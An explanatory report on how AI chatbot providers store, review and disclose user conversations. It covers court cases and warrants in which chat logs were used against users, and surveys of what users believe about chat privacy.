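# What users believe about the privacy of AI chats, and whether disclaimers tell them their words can be used against them

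## What happens to a message typed into a chatbot, and in what sense is it private?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, all made by American companies. People use them to draft letters and write code, and also to talk about illness, debt, failing marriages and trouble with the law. Hundreds of millions of people confide in them every day, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a legal study of five such products.

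The models behind these products run on the companies' computers, not on the user's phone, so every message goes to the company (the provider), which usually keeps a copy. The chat log is the stored record of what the user typed or uploaded and what the chatbot answered. The provider's staff can open it in some circumstances. A court can order the provider to hand it over, and a lawyer can then use the text against the user. Whether a chat is "private" depends on which of these people the user wants to keep it from.

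### From the text box to the backup copy

Suppose a worker falls out with an employer over unpaid overtime, copies some payroll files onto a memory stick and resigns. That evening the worker opens a chatbot on a personal account, describes what happened, names the company, and asks whether taking the files was a crime.

The message is encrypted as it crosses the internet, so an eavesdropper cannot read it. The provider may encrypt the stored copy too. Encryption protects the worker against thieves and snoops, but the provider can still read the message. Anthropic encrypts Claude chats in transit and in storage, yet it lets designated staff read them to enforce its usage rules, or when a user has agreed to share a chat as feedback.

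The provider stores the message under the worker's account. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, the company collects the text and any uploaded files. It also collects the account holder's name, contact details and date of birth, the type of device, the time of the request, and the internet address, from which it works out a rough location. Anyone who later obtained the whole record could easily show who wrote the message and when. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays in a personal account until the user deletes it, even if it is archived.

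Software then checks the message for forbidden content. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as harmless or threatening), blocklists, and AI models that reason about whether a text breaks the rules. If one of these tools flags a chat, a member of staff may read it. OpenAI typically responds to a problem with a warning or a blocked reply, and bans accounts only in a very limited set of cases. A question about payroll files would probably pass, but the software still checks it, and a false alarm could lead a member of staff to read it.

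Flagging is only one route to human review, meaning the reading of conversations by the provider's staff or contractors. OpenAI gives four reasons why authorised people may open a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of model improvement removes only the last of these. The company restrains reading out of curiosity by limiting access to people who need it, logging each access, and requiring privacy training first. Providers may also cut the link between a chat and its author before review. Google, for instance, disconnects chats from users' accounts before outside reviewers receive them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. That helps less when the text itself identifies the author, for example by naming an employer, giving the date of a resignation and describing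 missing files.

Google says that people review "a subset of chats", so for most messages the chance of being read by a person may be low. The user has no good way of finding out. Christakis recommends that providers notify people, where feasible, when a conversation goes to a reviewer.

Providers can also use chats to train models, which means running large amounts of text through a model and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its later answers. Christakis found in February 2026 that providers commonly train on consumer chats unless the user turns the setting off, which is called a training opt-out. The opt-out applies only to future training. A provider cannot reliably remove a chat's influence from a finished model, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* accordingly excludes training runs already under way from the opt-out. At OpenAI, if a user who has opted out clicks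 thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, the company may train on that entire conversation.

When people voice fears about training, they tend to worry that the chatbot will repeat their story to a stranger. This cannot happen immediately, because providers train models in periodic runs, not during the conversation. It could happen later. Christakis cites experiments in which researchers got commercial models to reproduce long passages from published novels. But those researchers already knew the opening words to enter, and there appear to be few publicly documented cases of a mainstream chatbot revealing one user's identifiable chats. For the worker, the readable copy in the chat log is a much more practical danger than anything the model retains from training.

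When memory is on, ChatGPT can carry details from one conversation into the next, so a chat about job applications three months later might draw on the quarrel over overtime. Some of those details are stored separately from the chat, which creates another copy. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting either the chat or the saved memory does not automatically delete the other, so a user who wants the information gone has to delete both. If the worker uploaded one of the payroll files, it may be stored in a separate library and need deleting as well.

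If the worker then deletes the chat, it vanishes from the screen immediately, and OpenAI schedules the copy on its systems for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for text it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. Other providers' periods differ. If Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Backups can add to the delay, and OpenAI warns business customers that its backups may hold a deleted library file for up to 30 more days.

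The worker could have started a temporary chat instead. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, and OpenAI does not train on them or make new memories from them unless the user later saves them. The company may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google holds temporary chats for 72 hours and may still use human reviewers during that time to protect its services and the public.

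### Four meanings of "private"

People use the word "private" for at least four conditions: other users cannot see the chat, nobody on the provider's staff reads it, the provider uses it only to produce the answer, or no court or police force can obtain it, as with a lawyer's files. Each can be true or false regardless of the others.

On an ordinary consumer account with the usual settings, no other customer can open the worker's message unless the worker shares it. Users can observe this kind of privacy, since the chat sits behind a password, and product language tends to describe it. OpenAI, for example, assures users that file content brought into a conversation is "only visible to you". That assurance makes sense only as a statement about other customers, because the company's authorised reviewers may open the same chat for any of the reasons above.

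The provider may also train its models on the message and save a memory from it. On ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in the United States, it may use past chats to choose advertisements if memory and ad personalisation are both on, though OpenAI does not share the conversations with advertisers. The provider also holds a record of the message, which a valid legal order can compel it to hand over. So the worker's chat is hidden from other customers, but not from the provider's staff or the courts.

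Each privacy setting changes only part of what happens to a message. A training opt-out restricts one kind of reuse. A temporary chat restricts more kinds and shortens the time a copy exists. Once deletion is complete, no copy remains in that place for anyone to read or demand. If a user keeps a chat log, no setting can prevent a court from ordering its disclosure.

### The legal terms

Suppose the employer sues over the payroll files. Both sides then enter discovery, which the U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines as the process by which lawyers learn about their opponent's case in preparation for trial. Lawyers commonly request documents during discovery, so the employer's lawyers can ask the worker for relevant chats, which are still in the worker's account, without contacting the provider.

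A subpoena is a command backed by a court's authority. U.S. Courts' *Subpoena* defines it only as an order to a witness to appear and testify, but *Legal Challenges to Protecting Confidentiality and Source Material*, the Digital Media Law Project's legal guide for people who gather news, explains that it can also demand documents and records. It can go to someone who is not a party to the lawsuit, such as a chatbot provider. A search warrant, which is used in criminal investigations, is a judge's permission for the police to search for and seize particular evidence. In the United States, the police must normally first show probable cause, a reasonable basis for thinking that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Either kind of demand can delay deletion. OpenAI reserves the right to keep data past its usual deletion date for reasons such as receiving a lawful subpoena. It also reserves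 the right to give data to the authorities without a subpoena, including when it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law.

Confidentiality is a duty or assurance that information will go no further. OpenAI's outside contractors owe such a duty, and a contractor who gossiped about the worker's files would break it. People most easily misunderstand confidentiality when they assume it protects them from a court order, which it normally does not. That protection requires privilege, a legal rule that keeps certain communications out of evidence. The standard example is a conversation between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. If the worker had told the same story to a lawyer, the employer could not ordinarily have demanded an account of it. Christakis finds no such professional secrecy for consumer chatbots, even when the conversation resembles a consultation.

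A related protection, called work product, covers material that someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit. LSU Law Center's *Attorney Work Product Doctrine* classes notes of a client interview as privileged and a lawyer's independent investigation for the client as work product. *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database*, maintained by the US law firm McGuireWoods, states that anyone, not just lawyers, can create work product if anticipated litigation is the motive. Work product protection is weaker than privilege, because an opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no other way to get it. Someone who used a chatbot to prepare for a lawsuit would have an argument for this protection, but someone who was only confiding in it would not.

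Notice is information given to a person about how others will use data on them, whether or not the person reads it. Consent is agreement, and informed consent is agreement given freely, to a specific use, by someone who understands what they are agreeing to. The worker who clicked past OpenAI's privacy policy, the company's full legal document on personal data, was given notice of its contents but may not know what it says.

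Providers also give shorter notices in or near the product. Some are privacy disclaimers, which cover who may see, keep or disclose what the user types. Others are accuracy disclaimers, which warn that the chatbot can make mistakes. Google has both on one page, where it warns that Gemini may produce inaccurate information and asks people not to enter "confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". A worker who heeds the accuracy warning will doubt the chatbot's opinion on the payroll files but won't learn from it who else can read the question. Even the privacy disclaimer is incomplete, since Google mentions reviewers and product improvement in that sentence but not courts or police.

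### Chats, searches and workplace accounts

Search engines have raised some of these questions for two decades, since they also process what people type on distant servers, keep it, and may use it for advertising. Christakis argues that chats are different in kind. In his example, a person types "symptoms headache nausea" into a search engine, but tells a chatbot that the headaches have gone on for three weeks, that they are terrified, that they have not told their wife, and that they cannot afford a specialist until next month. The chat reveals the person's fear, marriage and finances as well as their symptoms, and the chatbot's conversational manner draws out more with each turn. A reviewer, thief or opposing lawyer who obtains the chat can read all of this.

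Chats and searches differ greatly where legal trouble is concerned, though calling this a difference in kind may be too strong. A year of searches can be very revealing, and the two products are merging as search engines add chatbots and chatbots add search. If the employer's lawyers found only a search for the law on taking company documents, they would have to guess at the reason, since the person might have been curious, or a student. In the chat, the worker has explained what happened, in order, and why. The question at the end also shows that the worker suspected the act might be illegal, which could matter in a case that depends on what the worker knew or intended.

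All of this applies to consumer accounts, the free and paid plans that individuals sign up for. Organisations buy business accounts on separate terms, usually with tighter limits on what the provider may do. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on content from business workspaces. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, when a company connects its own software to Claude, Anthropic normally deletes the inputs and outputs within 30 days, and the company can negotiate an agreement under which Anthropic retains no data.

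Those protections belong to the customer, which is the employer. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account may be able to access its users' content. If someone signs up on their own with a work email address, OpenAI may still tell the employer that the account exists. If the worker had typed the story about the payroll files into the company's chatbot account, the provider would probably have done less with it, but the employer might have been able to read it without going to court.

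## How have chats been used against the people who typed them?

Employers who read work accounts, police, and opponents in a lawsuit may all get hold of a chat and use it against its author. For *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Washington Post reporters Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) searched public records and local news stories and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. The cases they describe include vandalism, stalking, securities fraud, a teenager's lawsuit against social media companies, and a dispute between a tyre salesman and his former employer. The true number is probably higher, because neither police nor parties to a lawsuit have to present in court everything they collect.

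In the second part of his study (June 2026), Christakis identifies four ways users can lose control of a conversation: the provider refers it to the police, the state compels the provider to disclose it, an opponent obtains it in a lawsuit, or a thief steals it. In criminal cases, the police often need none of these because the suspect gives them the phone.

### The phone in the user's hand

Michael Price, who directs litigation at the Fourth Amendment Center of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Post that when chats turn up in criminal cases, it is often because the person who typed them let the police see them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally entitles people to refuse a search of their phone until the police have a warrant, but Price finds that most people consent anyway. Someone who unlocks a phone for an officer may not be thinking about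 the chatbot app.

Police in Springfield, Missouri, suspected a university student, Ryan Schaefer, of damaging 17 cars in a campus car park one night in August 2025. When they came to his home the next month, he agreed to let them search his phone. They found a ChatGPT conversation from about 3:47 on the morning of the damage, in which he described smashing several cars and asked, "Is there any way they could know it was me". According to the police report and arrest warrant, officers arrested him several days later because of those statements. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and a judge sentenced him to five years of probation.

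If a suspect refuses, the police can apply for a warrant to search the device. Prosecutors obtained the Claude chats of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, from devices searched under a broader warrant. In February 2026, a federal judge rejected his claim that the chats were privileged. In both cases the evidence came from the user's own devices, so the provider's rules on human review and legal requests made no difference.

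### The opponent in a lawsuit

In a civil case, the other side's lawyers can request a person's chats without a warrant, and usually without involving a judge unless the two sides disagree about what to hand over. The person will normally know about the request, because they or their lawyer must collect the material.

The Post identifies one such person only as R.K.C., a boy who sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their apps caused him years of addiction and mental health problems. In October 2024, when he was 14, he asked ChatGPT about something his father had said: if a million-dollar settlement didn't make him happy, what would? Defence lawyers put this and other intimate conversations into the public record. The question could help a defendant suggest that the family wanted money, or that the boy's unhappiness had other causes. R.K.C. later settled with three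 of the companies and dropped his case against Meta. One of his lawyers, Mike Morgan, said the logs had "no bearing" on how the case ended, so the clearest harm was to the boy's privacy.

The Michigan tyre salesman's chats did him more legal damage. His former employer had sued him, alleging that he solicited its customers after moving to a rival, and he denied electronically signing a noncompete agreement. After several months of discovery, his own lawyer offered a complete search of his devices to show openness. It turned up a ChatGPT conversation, begun after he was sued, in which he asked whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted a year earlier, even under a subpoena. The employer argued that he had tampered with evidence. In August 2026 the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally held back information and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

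An opponent can also subpoena the provider. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses anything in a civil case, "where legally possible and appropriate", which would give them a chance to object. The company's published totals cover only government requests, so they don't show how often private litigants subpoena it.

### A demand on the provider

Police who cannot get into a phone, or don't know whose phone they want, can seek the chats from the AI provider. The main American statute governing such requests is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and answers are "contents" of electronic communications under the Act, as search queries and web form entries were in earlier cases, and that police therefore need a warrant to obtain them.

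OpenAI (2025) follows the same rule. Except in emergencies, it requires at least a subpoena or court order before it gives the police account details, such as a name, email address or payment record, and a warrant or its equivalent before it gives them chats. The policy of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which one the company requires for chats, though the FBI did use a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, calls it an open question whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot conversations. If it does not, users depend on the statute and company policy, which are both easier to change than the Constitution.

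The first publicly known federal warrant for OpenAI user data came to light in October 2025. According to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), an undercover Homeland Security agent had been chatting with the anonymous administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers, which the government used to obtain a warrant for information about whoever had entered those prompts, including the person's other conversations, name, address and payment data. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet.

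The target of such a warrant may have no chance to object, because a court can forbid the provider to tell them. Deleting the chat may not help either, because investigators can send a preservation request, which asks the provider to set aside a copy while they seek a warrant or other order. Christakis warns that these requests undermine both the delete button and temporary chats without users noticing. Anthropic received seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts, but only two requests for the content of chats.

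OpenAI publishes its own counts every six months. The table combines its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 with the latest figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Government requests to OpenAI | Account details only | Content of chats | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

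Requests for content rose elevenfold between the first of these periods and the last, but they are still very rare for a product of this size. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, when about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. That is roughly one account for every 9.5 million weekly users, or about one in two million counting the 307 accounts for which it disclosed only account details.

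Those ratios are reassuring for someone who has no dealings with the police, but they are little help in estimating the risk to a person already under investigation. That would require knowing how many suspects use ChatGPT and how often investigators ask for their chats. OpenAI's table also leaves out national security demands, which US law allows it to report only as a range. For the second half of 2025 the range was 0 to 249. The figures also exclude searches of suspects' own phones, which Price describes as a common way to obtain chats.

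### Everyone who typed the same prompt

Investigators used the 2025 warrant to try to identify the author of a piece of text, whereas a traditional warrant seeks evidence about a known suspect. Pfefferkorn calls this a reverse prompt warrant, by analogy with the reverse keyword warrants that police have served on Google to find out who searched for a particular phrase.

She considers the 2025 warrant properly limited. The agent already had good reason to suspect the person who had entered the prompts, and the answers were so long and specific that a second account was very unlikely to match. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a meeting held by the Global Network Initiative, a membership organisation concerned with privacy and free expression. Abdalla also calls the request appropriately scoped, but warns that governments could misuse the technique without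 safeguards.

The danger grows as the text police search for becomes more ordinary. Suppose police were investigating the theft of payroll files described in the previous section and asked for every account that had mentioned the company and the word "payroll" that month. The results might include the worker, but also a bookkeeper drafting a memo, a colleague worried about late wages and a student writing about the firm. Police would have the private conversations of several people they had no evidence against. Pfefferkorn raises the same concern about prompts on protests, abortion or immigration status, which the government might search to find people it disfavours.

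OpenAI's policy offers some protection, since it requires each demand to "unambiguously identify" the accounts at issue. But Pfefferkorn reasons that if the company could find one account from a prompt, it could probably produce a list of several. Such demands could multiply quickly, as geofence warrants did at Google. Police use these warrants to request data on every phone that was in a given area at a given time. After Google began complying with them, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

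On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about geofence warrants, that police carry out a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain a person's phone location data from Google, even if the data cover only a few hours (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Police therefore need a valid warrant. But the majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in that case was specific enough and had enough evidence behind it (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*). The validity of a broad reverse prompt warrant would depend on the same questions. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn predicted that it would not settle the matter for AI, and she still treated broad reverse prompt warrants as a future risk.

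### Millions of strangers' chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023, alleging that they had built their AI systems on its articles without permission. Other newspapers and a group of authors brought related claims. The plaintiffs wanted to see ChatGPT's responses to users to show that it reproduced their work, so the chats of people with no part in the dispute became evidence.

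On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, magistrate judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI could therefore no longer keep its usual promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, tried to join the case. He objected that nobody had warned users, that he had learned of the order by chance from an online forum, and that saving only ChatGPT's answers would not protect anyone, because the answers often restate the questions. *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* reports that Wang did not accept his description of her order. OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended in late September 2025, after it had saved several months' worth.

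Meanwhile the plaintiffs first asked to see 120 million logged conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI then tried to hand over only those in the sample that related to the plaintiffs' work, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed on 24 November, that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the infringement claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. By 10 December, when OpenAI (2025) updated its objections, the authors were due to receive the logs as well.

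District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. National Law Review (2026) reports that he called users' privacy interests "sincere" but noted that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. He also relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the material. Removing identifying details protects people less if they named themselves in the chat.

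The plaintiffs immediately asked for more chats, including deleted ones that many had thought they could not get, according to Belanger's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, give the same number and describe the conversations as anonymous and "recently discovered".

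Christakis's summary confusingly refers to "a further 108 million de-identified conversations in all". According to these reports, the later order added 88 million conversations to the original 20 million, for a total of 108 million.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, including logs, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The main copyright questions were still awaiting a ruling on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The plaintiffs want the chats as evidence against OpenAI, and none of these reports describes anyone using them against a user. Users did lose control over deleting their chats, and most had no say in it.

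### When the provider calls the police

A provider can also report a user to the police on its own initiative, without a judge's approval. The user may first hear of it when officers arrive. If an OpenAI reviewer finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" in a flagged chat, the company reports the user to law enforcement.

In May 2026 OpenAI contacted the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida man. According to a police affidavit, he had repeatedly told ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. The FBI alerted local police, who identified the woman and found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. They arrested him and charged him with stalking and making electronic threats. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation. The police took the chats as a sign that his threats were credible, but they also had the messages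 he had sent her. OpenAI also alerted the FBI to a man in Brazil who had told ChatGPT that he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and the Brazilian authorities arrested him.

OpenAI is under pressure to report more people, largely because of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had banned the alleged attacker's account before the shooting for breaking its rules, but decided not to tell the Canadian authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. Families of victims of that shooting and of one at Florida State University have sued OpenAI, which has said it will be more proactive about alerting the authorities. In the Florida litigation, it maintains that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's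 Crimes*.

A lower threshold for reporting might prevent some attacks, but it would also send the police to more people who were venting, writing fiction or describing thoughts they would never act on. Even if OpenAI wrongly reported only one in a million of its 800 million weekly users each week, the police would receive 800 mistaken reports a week. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous, and expecting one may stop people from talking about violent or suicidal thoughts. Christakis, whose examples include an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, finds that the criteria for referral, the number of referrals and the error rate are almost entirely hidden from the public. OpenAI declined to tell the Post how many users it had reported.

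Canadian authorities are trying to learn more about the Tumbler Ridge decision. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI also tried and failed to keep the attacker's chats secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

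OpenAI does publish counts of one kind of referral. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which makes the reports available to the police. OpenAI filed 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, more than 800 times the number of government requests it received for chat content. At least for this type of crime, then, most contact between OpenAI and the authorities starts with OpenAI. One person may be the subject of many reports, and the total does not include how many led to an investigation.

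### Employers and thieves

Whether employees find out that their employer has read their work account depends on workplace rules and local law. None of the cases that Waldvogel and De Vynck describe involves an employer reading chats this way. The tyre salesman's former employer obtained his chats through discovery. But court records are unlikely to show such access, because an employer who reads a chat and disciplines the employee who wrote it leaves no public record unless someone sues.

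The amount an employer or investigator could find is also growing. At the Global Network Initiative's meeting, the technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy said that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, may have access to email, workplace messages, browsing history, screenshots and passwords. He added, Abdalla reports, that governments can obtain this material only if the company keeps it in a form it can link to a particular user. Christakis similarly notes that memory, logging and connected tools make chatbots more useful but also make the stored record more revealing to anyone who obtains it.

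Thieves can also get hold of chats. Christakis lists databases left open to the internet, stolen login details and leaks through sharing features among the incidents so far. Laws in many places require companies to notify people after a breach, but by then someone else already has the chats, and he argues that the more important question is how much the provider should have kept.

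## What do users believe about who can see their chats?

Surveys mostly show that the public does not assume AI chats are private, although the Missouri student who told ChatGPT about smashing several cars presumably did not expect the police to read it. Most people distrust AI companies with their personal information, and on average users doubt that their chats will stay private. But many don't know the specific ways in which someone else could obtain a chat, and many are wrong about what happens when they delete one. A person can suspect AI companies of misusing data without ever imagining that an opposing lawyer might read a chat aloud in court.

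### General distrust

The best national figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. In Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 71% thought the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, only 3% thought it would become more secure, and the rest expected little difference or weren't sure. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents to the same survey had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

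DuckDuckGo, which markets its search engine and chatbot service on privacy, got a similar result in June 2026. In its *Survey* of 1,944 US adults, 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, and 39% did not trust them at all.

Pew's numbers deserve more weight than DuckDuckGo's because Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, while DuckDuckGo used an online panel that people choose to join. But Pew's question about personal information covered AI in general, so someone who fears scams that use cloned voices would give the same answer as someone who thinks OpenAI's staff read chats.

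Pew asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't, and 54% said concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason, second only to lack of interest. Since about half of American adults don't use chatbots, more than a quarter of all adults avoid them at least partly because of this concern. Chatbot users are therefore probably less worried than the public as a whole, and national figures may overstate their distrust.

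A later Pew Research Center survey, reported in *Mixed comfort levels sharing personal health information with chatbots*, supports this. In June 2026, among people who already use chatbots for health questions, 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. However, people who are comfortable sharing this information don't necessarily believe it will stay secret, since some may expect a stranger to read it and not mind.

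Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They asked respondents to rate their agreement with statements from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). Agreement averaged 40 for the statement that their chats with bots like ChatGPT would stay private, and 64 for the statement that they had privacy concerns about their ChatGPT conversations. When asked to classify 14 kinds of personal information, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered chats more sensitive than emails, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

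An average of 40 indicates mild doubt, but participants disagreed a lot. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, was almost 28 points. If the answers followed a bell curve, a little over a third of participants were above the midpoint, meaning they expected their chats to stay private. So the claim that users think chats are private is wrong about the average user in this sample, but may be right about a large minority.

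The sample also had a higher share of men, Democrats and graduates than the US population. Participants could have taken "private" to mean anything from invisible to other customers to beyond the reach of the courts. Someone who expected hackers to steal the chats would have disagreed with the statement, and so would someone who expected a subpoena.

### When do users accept sharing?

Tran and colleagues also investigated what makes sharing a chat acceptable. They started from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity. It holds that privacy requires information to move in ways that fit the norms of the setting where someone disclosed it, so information can be shared without violating privacy. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to inform a specialist, but would be outraged if the doctor told the patient's employer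 the same thing.

The theory describes any movement of information by five features: who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it moves. Nissenbaum calls these conditions, such as the person's consent or a promise of confidentiality, the transmission principle. Changing any of the five features can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation.

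To test which features matter for chats, Tran and colleagues wrote a short story with seven blanks, which a computer filled at random. One participant might read that a US insurance company had received their chats about health to personalise advertising, that nobody had told them about the collection, and that their identity and personal details were still in the text. Another might read that a hospital in the European Union had received their anonymised chats about work. Each participant read 30 stories and rated how appropriate and how concerning each use of their data was, again from 0 to 100.

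This gave the researchers 9,000 ratings on each scale. The blanks varied independently, so the researchers could compare all the stories featuring an insurer with all those featuring a hospital, and the other details would roughly cancel out. Their statistical model also accounted for some people rating everything harshly.

Participants disliked most of what they read. The average rating was 38 for appropriateness and 67 for concern. Three features made a detectable difference:

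- **Consent and awareness.** If nobody had told the user about the collection, appropriateness fell by about 4 points and concern rose by about 2, compared with stories in which someone had asked for consent in advance.
- **Identifying details.** If these stayed in the text, appropriateness fell by 2 points and concern rose by slightly more.
- **Anonymisation.** Without it, appropriateness fell by just over 1 point. The rise in concern was about as large, but narrowly missed statistical significance.

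The recipient, the purpose, the country and the topic of the chats had no detectable effect on participants' acceptability ratings. Participants did not rate a hospital as a more acceptable recipient than an insurance company or a big technology company, or fighting terrorism as a more acceptable purpose than personalising advertisements.

These effects are very small on a 100-point scale. According to the model, a story in which a US hospital received the chats to improve users' experience with AI, with all three safeguards in place, would score about 41 for appropriateness. Without the safeguards, it would score about 34. So even with all three, participants leaned towards calling the sharing inappropriate.

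The paper's emphasis on informed consent also goes a little beyond its data. Participants gave similar ratings to stories in which they were only told about the data collection and stories in which they were asked for consent. The stories never said whether they had agreed. The result fits a simpler explanation, that people dislike finding out that a company has collected their data without telling them.

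The recipient made no difference, which is surprising because contextual integrity would predict that it matters a great deal. Tran and colleagues suggest that users may object to any sharing of chats, or may care about distinctions that the stories left out. The format may also have contributed. The three features that had an effect (consent, anonymisation and identifying details) came last in every story, and someone reading the thirtieth near-identical paragraph could easily have skipped to the end.

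*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences in concern between uses of chats. It asked 211 UK users how concerned they were about each of ten scenarios. 59% were quite or very concerned about a company using chats about budgeting to predict a user's financial behaviour and selling the predictions to credit agencies. Only 29% felt that way about the authorities using a chat as evidence in a criminal investigation, and 9% about a company training its models on chats. These scenarios often included the consequences for the user, such as a damaged credit score, whereas Tran and colleagues' stories ended once the recipient had the data. Users may care more about what the holder of a chat does to them than about who the holder is.

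Participants in the American study also accepted some reuse. On average, they were willing to give a chatbot access to their chat history (63 out of 100) but not their email (17) in exchange for more personalised answers. This fits contextual integrity quite well, because the chat history stays in the product where the user typed it.

None of Tran and colleagues' stories involved a court, a police officer or an opponent in a lawsuit. The closest was a government agency fighting terrorism. Their results are good evidence that users dislike companies and institutions sharing their chats, but not evidence of how users feel about disclosure under a court order, or of whether they know it can happen.

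### Do users know that courts can obtain chats?

DuckDuckGo asked respondents whether they knew six facts about mainstream chatbots:

- courts and police can subpoena chats;
- chats can become public in a lawsuit;
- employers can access work accounts;
- the settings for deleting chats or stopping storage vary by provider;
- free accounts often have weaker privacy than paid ones;
- human employees can review chats.

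Only 25% knew about subpoenas, and 43% knew none of the six. These figures include people who don't use chatbots and have had little reason to find out. About a third of self-described active AI users knew none.

DuckDuckGo has an interest in these results, since its announcement ends by recommending its own chatbot service, which it describes as private and anonymous. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) notes that the company ran the study itself. DuckDuckGo set quotas so that the sample resembled the US population in age, gender and region, but did not weight the results afterwards. Its stated margin of error, about 2 percentage points, does not account for differences between people who join survey panels and everyone else. The 25% figure could still be accurate, but these are reasons to look for other measurements.

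In October 2025, Kolmogorov Law, a California law firm, surveyed 1,000 adults who had used chatbots. According to the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site, 50% of them were unaware that their conversations could be subpoenaed and used in court, so up to half were aware, twice DuckDuckGo's figure. The firm also has an interest in the result, since people who worry about subpoenas might take their questions to a lawyer instead of a chatbot.

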